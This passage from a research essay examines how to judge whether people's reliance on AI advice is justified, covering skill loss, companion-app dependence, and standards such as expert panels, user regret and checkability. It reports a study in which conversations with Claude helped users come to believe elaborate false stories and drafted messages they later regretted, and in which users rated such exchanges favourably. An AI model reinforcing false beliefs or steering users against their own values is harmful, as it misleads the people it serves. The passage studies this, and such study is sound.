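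Losing a skill does not always matter much. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They think losing a skill disempowers people only if they need it to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on those values. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly accept that calculators have made people somewhat slower at mental arithmetic. They worry more about language models because these affect reasoning, writing and judgment at once, and are not reliable enough in all these areas to make up for the loss. More reliable models would weaken the second reason, but people who had lost the ability to weigh evidence would also find it harder to tell whether a better model deserved trust.

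Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance mostly study one-off interactions and rarely measure lost skill. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It tested explanations that contrast the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made, and measured how much people learned as well as their accuracy and over-reliance. Testing people without the AI every few months, and comparing them with a group that never had it, would extend this approach to long-term use.

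Testing an AI's skill cannot show whether emotional dependence on it is justified. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who kept using it for companionship tended to have lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The researchers corrected statistically for the 63 percent who did not return, but they did not assign anyone to use the service, so some people may have kept using it because they were growing lonelier. Such a pattern can develop even if no message is false or badly meant.

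### Substitutes for a right answer

When there is no right answer to count, researchers can judge reliance by some other standard. All the obvious candidates make mistakes.

| Reliance is acceptable if | Would wrongly approve | Would wrongly condemn |
|---|---|---|
| Experts endorse the advice | Following conventional advice that does not suit this person | Following unusual advice that suits the person's own values |
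| The user is glad of it later | Acting on a false belief that the user still holds | Following good advice that turned out badly |
| The user thought about it carefully | Being misled by a plausible explanation after careful thought | Quickly following a system with an excellent record |
| The user could not have checked it | Following uncheckable advice from a system known to be poor | Not checking when that would cost more than a mistake |

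In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies to people seeking advice on Reddit, both overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Such a panel can catch dangerous or foolish advice, but it judges only how the advice reads and can't show what happens to the person who follows it. Experts also agree least on the subjective questions for which researchers most need their judgment. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that experts agreed well on clear, observable behavior in supportive conversations but less well on more subjective qualities. When a panel is divided, reporting the split would be more honest than treating the majority view as the right answer.

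Sharma and colleagues give reasons to doubt users' own verdicts as a standard for judging personal advice. They used software to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers work. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their values or lead them to act against those values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

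Users' later regret reveals some kinds of harm but not others. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many soon regretted it, and one wrote, "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users came to believe elaborate false stories, such as that people were conspiring against them, and most still believed these stories at the end of the conversation. A user's later judgment is therefore least useful when the advice has changed the beliefs the user judges it by. The researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, so they would have missed anyone who regretted a message a month later.

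Evaluators can judge how people reached a decision without waiting for an outcome. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. People seldom adopted the advice when the justification was bad, which suggests that they were weighing the reasons rather than simply obeying. But a skilled writer or a language model can give good-sounding reasons for a bad conclusion. The experts in Morrison and colleagues' study were presumably thinking about the photographs when a well-matched set led them to abandon a right answer.

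The last standard is how well the user could have checked the AI's answer. Fok and Weld describe cases that range from easy to hard to check. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, anyone can confirm it in seconds, so accepting a wrong answer would be careless. Checking a highlighted path through a maze can confirm that there is a way out, but finding the path invalid does not prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to the recommended exit would help little, whereas the shortest paths to all three would show which is nearest. Predictions about what someone will do are the hardest to check, because chance limits what any check can establish.

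Personal advice usually mixes these kinds of claim. A chatbot that advises someone to leave a job may base this on a notice period, a savings figure and a view about how much that person values security. Researchers can check the first two and count how often users accept errors in them. For the third, they can ask users what they value before the conversation and again some weeks later, and see whether the decision fits both answers.
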